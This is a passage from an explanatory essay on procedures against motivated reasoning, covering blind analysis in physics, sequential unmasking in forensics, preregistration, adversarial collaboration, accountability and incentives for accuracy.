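Among the 788 applicants in the main analysis, 7.8% caught the error when it produced the expected result. The rate was about 1.4 percentage points higher when the result was unexpected (95% confidence interval roughly zero to 2.8). Ferman and Finamor correctly describe this as an increase of almost 20%, but more than 90% of applicants missed the error either way. The experiment also concerns expectations, and applicants had no particular reason to want the programme to work.

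Blind analysis prevents this uneven checking by hiding the result until the checking is finished. A computer holds the real results but displays them with random noise, a systematic distortion or scrambled labels (Stanford University, 2015). The social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called in a 2015 essay for researchers outside physics to use the method more widely.

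A physicist can even hide a result from himself. In 1932, Frank Dunnington was measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, for which earlier experiments had given widely different values. His answer depended on an angle in the apparatus, and *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* recounts that he measured this angle accurately only when he had finished the analysis and was ready to publish.

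A more elaborate version appears in *Measurement of Ω_m, Ω_Λ from a blind analysis of Type Ia supernovae*, by Conley and colleagues (2006). They used exploding stars to estimate how much matter and how much dark energy the universe contains. They had to decide which stars to leave out because of poor data, and those decisions could change the answer. The procedure went roughly like this:

1. A program calculated the two true values but did not display them.
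2. It added a fixed, hidden amount to each value.
3. It altered the brightness of every star to match the false values, and repeated the calculation.
4. The team worked with the altered data and the false values while they settled which stars to use and how to fit the data.
5. Once they had settled everything, they ran the program without the hidden amounts.

The researchers could still check their analysis despite the disguise. A star that did not fit the general pattern still stood out, and if leaving out one star changed the true value for matter by 0.1, it changed the false value by about 0.1 too. They could see how much each decision changed the result, but not whether it brought them closer to the answer they expected. They also had to estimate their margin of error before seeing the true result, since otherwise they could have explained away a surprise by widening the margin.

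The measured value for matter was 1.26, with a very large margin of error. When the researchers combined their data with measurements of galaxies and assumed that space is flat, they got 0.25. A team that had seen 1.26 on the first day might have kept looking for a mistake until the number came down.

*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) describes another team that knew the mass of a crucial weight only to within 1%, while somebody outside the collaboration kept the exact figure. The team worried about "slackening of analysis effort" once their answer began to look right, the same mistake the shipowner made when he stopped at the first good report. In another experiment, a plus or minus sign was hidden so that the physicists could not tell whether each correction raised or lowered the result.

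Large collaborations can also divide the work. According to *Methods for a blind analysis of isobar data* (2019), the STAR collaboration freezes its analysis code before anyone applies it to the real data, and a later review confirms that the physicists used the frozen version. Experts who have to see the real data early to calibrate the detector take no part in the blind analysis.

It is hard to say how much bias blind analysis prevents. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, call the evidence that bias affected earlier measurements "circumstantial". *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) describes a group that claimed to have found free quarks after correcting its raw data and choosing which runs of the experiment to accept. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested a blind analysis, and the group published no further results on free quarks.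 This suggests that bias contributed to the original claim, though the group may have stopped publishing for other reasons. MacCoun thinks researchers should test blind analysis as they would a medical treatment.

Blinding usually takes longer, and it doesn't make a result correct. Conley and colleagues' policy was that if they found a mistake after seeing the answer, they would correct it and publish both versions. An old objection from medicine is that a blinded research team might not notice that a treatment was harming patients. MacCoun's answer is to have a separate, unblinded team monitor the patients.

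### Showing an examiner one thing at a time

*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* also quotes a warning that these techniques may not work when a person has to inspect each case by eye. Forensic examiners work this way. A laboratory can't add a hidden number to a fingerprint, but it can control what examiners see and when they see it.

The order in which an examiner sees fingerprints matters because a suspect's print can influence how the examiner reads a smudged one from a crime scene. In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked an Oregon lawyer, Brandon Mayfield, to the Madrid train bombings. The US Justice Department's inspector general later concluded that the examiners first noticed real similarities, and that Mayfield's print then led them to see details in the crime-scene print that were not there.

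Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2015 called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner first studies the crime-scene fingerprint and records its features. She then sees the suspect's print and has to document any changes she makes to her first description. Somebody else holds back information she doesn't need, such as a confession. An examiner may still decide too readily that two prints match, but she can't change her description of the crime-scene print to fit the suspect's without recording the change.

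Blinding would also help with the forensic psychologists who gave higher risk scores when they thought the prosecution had hired them. If they did not know which side had hired them, they could not lean towards it. MacCoun suggests that expert witnesses could sometimes apply their preferred methods to blinded data.

Orchestra auditions held behind a screen are the most famous example of hiding a person's identity, but the evidence that they reduce bias is weaker than their fame suggests. Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse concluded in 2000 that screens had helped women advance. Critics have pointed out that many of their estimates were very imprecise, and the estimated effect in the semi-final rounds went against women.

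### One question and 71 teams

Social scientists make many choices during an analysis, and they often see their results as they go. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 71 teams received the same data and were asked whether immigration reduces public support for social welfare programmes. The 158 researchers had already said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Their 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

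Borjas and Breznau found that the estimates tended to follow the teams' views. Among anti-immigration teams, 11.9% of estimates were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% among pro-immigration teams. No single decision mattered much, but combinations of five decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the average difference that remained after adjusting for the researchers' disciplines and experience. One was whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country or the number arriving, and either choice is easy to defend.

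This finding would be a good example of how a wish can affect a result through ordinary-looking steps, but it is disputed. Only nine teams were anti-immigration, and the average estimates differed little before the adjustment for discipline. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argue that a coding error effectively excluded 80 estimates, from four teams, that contradicted the hypothesis. When they corrected it, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that there was no coding error and stand by their conclusions.

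Both sides tried many alternative analyses. Borjas and Breznau found an effect of ideology in 88% of 883 models, using a lenient threshold for significance. Auspurg and Brüderl found no effect in 81 of 84 models, according to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. There is no obviously right way to choose which alternatives to try.

It would be unwise to rely on the claim that ideology drove the estimates until somebody resolves the dispute over it. Nobody disputes that the estimates vary widely, however, and that spread shows how much a researcher's hopes could influence the result. A researcher who hopes for a negative effect could try several reasonable analyses, find one that gives it, and sincerely regard that one as the best.

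### Promising to publish before seeing the result

Preregistration narrows researchers' choices by having them publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the data. Readers can then tell which decisions they made in advance. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds, so researchers have less reason to want a positive result.

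*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

Motivated reasoning does not account for the whole gap. Journals have preferred positive results, and researchers often don't submit negative ones. Suppose that 44% of all tests come out positive and that every positive result is published. For 96% of published results to be positive, only about 3 in 100 negative results could be published. Filtering that severe would produce the whole gap even if nobody misjudged their own data. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, and many of the registered reports were attempts to replicate earlier findings.

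Preregistration may do much less to limit bias when the journal hasn't promised to publish the study whatever its results. In a set of 193 preregistered psychology studies, an average of 69% of results were positive, compared with 68% in 193 similar studies without preregistration. The preregistered studies had larger samples, which should help them detect real effects and might hide some benefit of preregistration, but adjusting for sample size did not reveal any. Researchers can also write vague plans or depart from them.

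A strict plan can be too rigid, because data often contain something nobody foresaw. *Flexible Yet Fair* therefore recommends blinding as well as preregistration. One person disguises the data and another designs the analysis, so the analyst can adapt to oddities without seeing which answer the changes favour.

### Working with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together, ideally agreeing beforehand on what each theory predicts. *How scientists fool themselves* lists collaboration with academic rivals among the strategies scientists are trying. Each side is motivated to find weaknesses the other would rather overlook, and a written prediction is harder to reinterpret when the result is unwelcome.

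Some of these projects have settled a question. Daniel Kahneman had reported that happiness stops rising above a certain income, and Matthew Killingsworth had reported that it keeps rising. With Barbara Mellers, they re-examined Killingsworth's data in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023) and found that happiness did level off, but only among the least happy people. In 1988 Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, with Edwin Locke as mediator, traced their conflicting results about goal-setting largely to how the experimenters had presented the goals. People responded better when experimenters explained a goal than when they curtly assigned it.

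Bigger theories are harder to settle through joint tests by rivals. In 2025 a large collaboration published tests of two leading theories of consciousness with 256 participants. The results conflicted with important predictions of both theories, but their main supporters did not give them up. Rivals seem more likely to agree on why two experiments came out differently than on whether one of them has spent a career on a wrong theory.

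### Having to explain yourself

Most people don't have a rival willing to work with them, but they may have to justify a decision to somebody. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a research review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, found that this kind of accountability encourages self-critical thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. Before people form an opinion, they must know that they will have to justify it. They must not know what their audience thinks, and they must believe that the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares how they reached the decision and has a legitimate reason to ask.

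People tend to move towards what they know their audience wants to hear, and to defend what they said once they have committed themselves. In an experiment Tetlock published in 1983, people read evidence from a murder case, and the evidence they read first had too much influence on their verdicts. Telling them before they read the evidence that they would have to justify their verdicts removed this effect, but telling them afterwards did not.

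So questioning the shipowner after he has declared his ship sound may mostly help him make better excuses. He would think more carefully if he knew, before the first survey, that a marine engineer he had never met would ask how he reached his decision, though he might still be no better at judging timber. Lerner and Tetlock also found that accountable people sometimes give too much weight to irrelevant details, perhaps because they don't want to seem to have ignored anything.

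In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved to help people persuade others and judge others' attempts to persuade them. On this theory, people reasoning alone naturally produce one-sided reasons and do not examine them very hard, because in a real argument somebody else would object. This fits well with Trouche's experiments, in which people rejected their own arguments when they thought somebody else had written them.

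In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, only 9% of people working alone solved Wason's four-card task, but 15 of 20 groups of five or six (75%) did. If each member had a 9% chance of solving the task alone, only about 40% of groups would contain at least one solver. Discussion apparently helped some groups find an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

Nobody in those groups had a reason to prefer a particular card, and anyone who understood the right answer could prove it to the others. Political and moral arguments rarely have either advantage. Mercier and Sperber accept that discussion among people who already agree tends to make them more extreme, since everyone gives reasons for the same side and nobody objects. Their evidence therefore supports arguing with people who disagree, whether or not their evolutionary theory is correct.

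### Paying for the right answer

One possible procedure is to pay people for accuracy. Republicans and Democrats give different answers to factual questions, such as those about unemployment under a particular president. John Bullock and colleagues reported in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015) that small payments for correct answers cut this gap by more than half. When people were also paid a little for admitting that they did not know, the gap shrank by about 80%.

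Some people had evidently been giving answers that favoured their side, and gave the ones they believed once they were paid for accuracy. Paying people in this way makes surveys more accurate without making anybody's reasoning less biased. Other experiments found smaller effects. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2023) paid people for correctly judging whether political headlines were true, which reduced partisan bias by about 30%. The debaters described earlier remained biased towards their assigned side even when they were offered ten times as much for accuracy.

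Payment can help when a person has the right answer available but needs a reason to use it, as many of Zimmermann's students did when he offered 50 euros for remembering bad news. It can't help people identify which of their sincere beliefs are wrong. Whoever pays also has to know the right answer or learn it later. Clifford's shipowner had the opposite incentive, because the insurers paid him when he was wrong about the ship.

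### Who controls the procedure

A procedure can fail when the person it is meant to restrain controls the details. From 1876, British law required ships to carry a load line showing how deeply they could safely be loaded, but for more than a decade it let the owners decide where to paint it. Researchers who write their own preregistration have some of the same freedom.

People also choose whether to use these procedures. MacCoun does not want to make blind analysis compulsory, but hopes that researchers who decline it will say so in their reports. People who feel objective see the least reason to do the extra work, and research on the bias blind spot suggests that most people feel objective. An employer or journal that requires a procedure from everyone does not have to persuade each person that they need it.

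Outside critics help only if they don't want the same conclusion as the person they are checking. Borjas and Breznau describe an experiment in which Norwegian researchers judged the design of an invented study. Those who read a version with a left-liberal conclusion rated the design more highly than those who read a version without one. Either their politics or their expectations could explain this, but in both cases an author who reached that conclusion would get lenient reviews. Reviewing the design before anyone knows the result prevents this. Similarly, a second surveyor adds little protection if he also depends on shipowners for his next job.

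People can't use these procedures for many private decisions. A woman wondering whether to stay in her marriage can't scramble the data, and the friends she consults may want the same answer she does. She could still write down what would change her mind, before the next few months give her a reason to change her criteria. But nobody would hold her to them, and she might later decide that the circumstances had changed.
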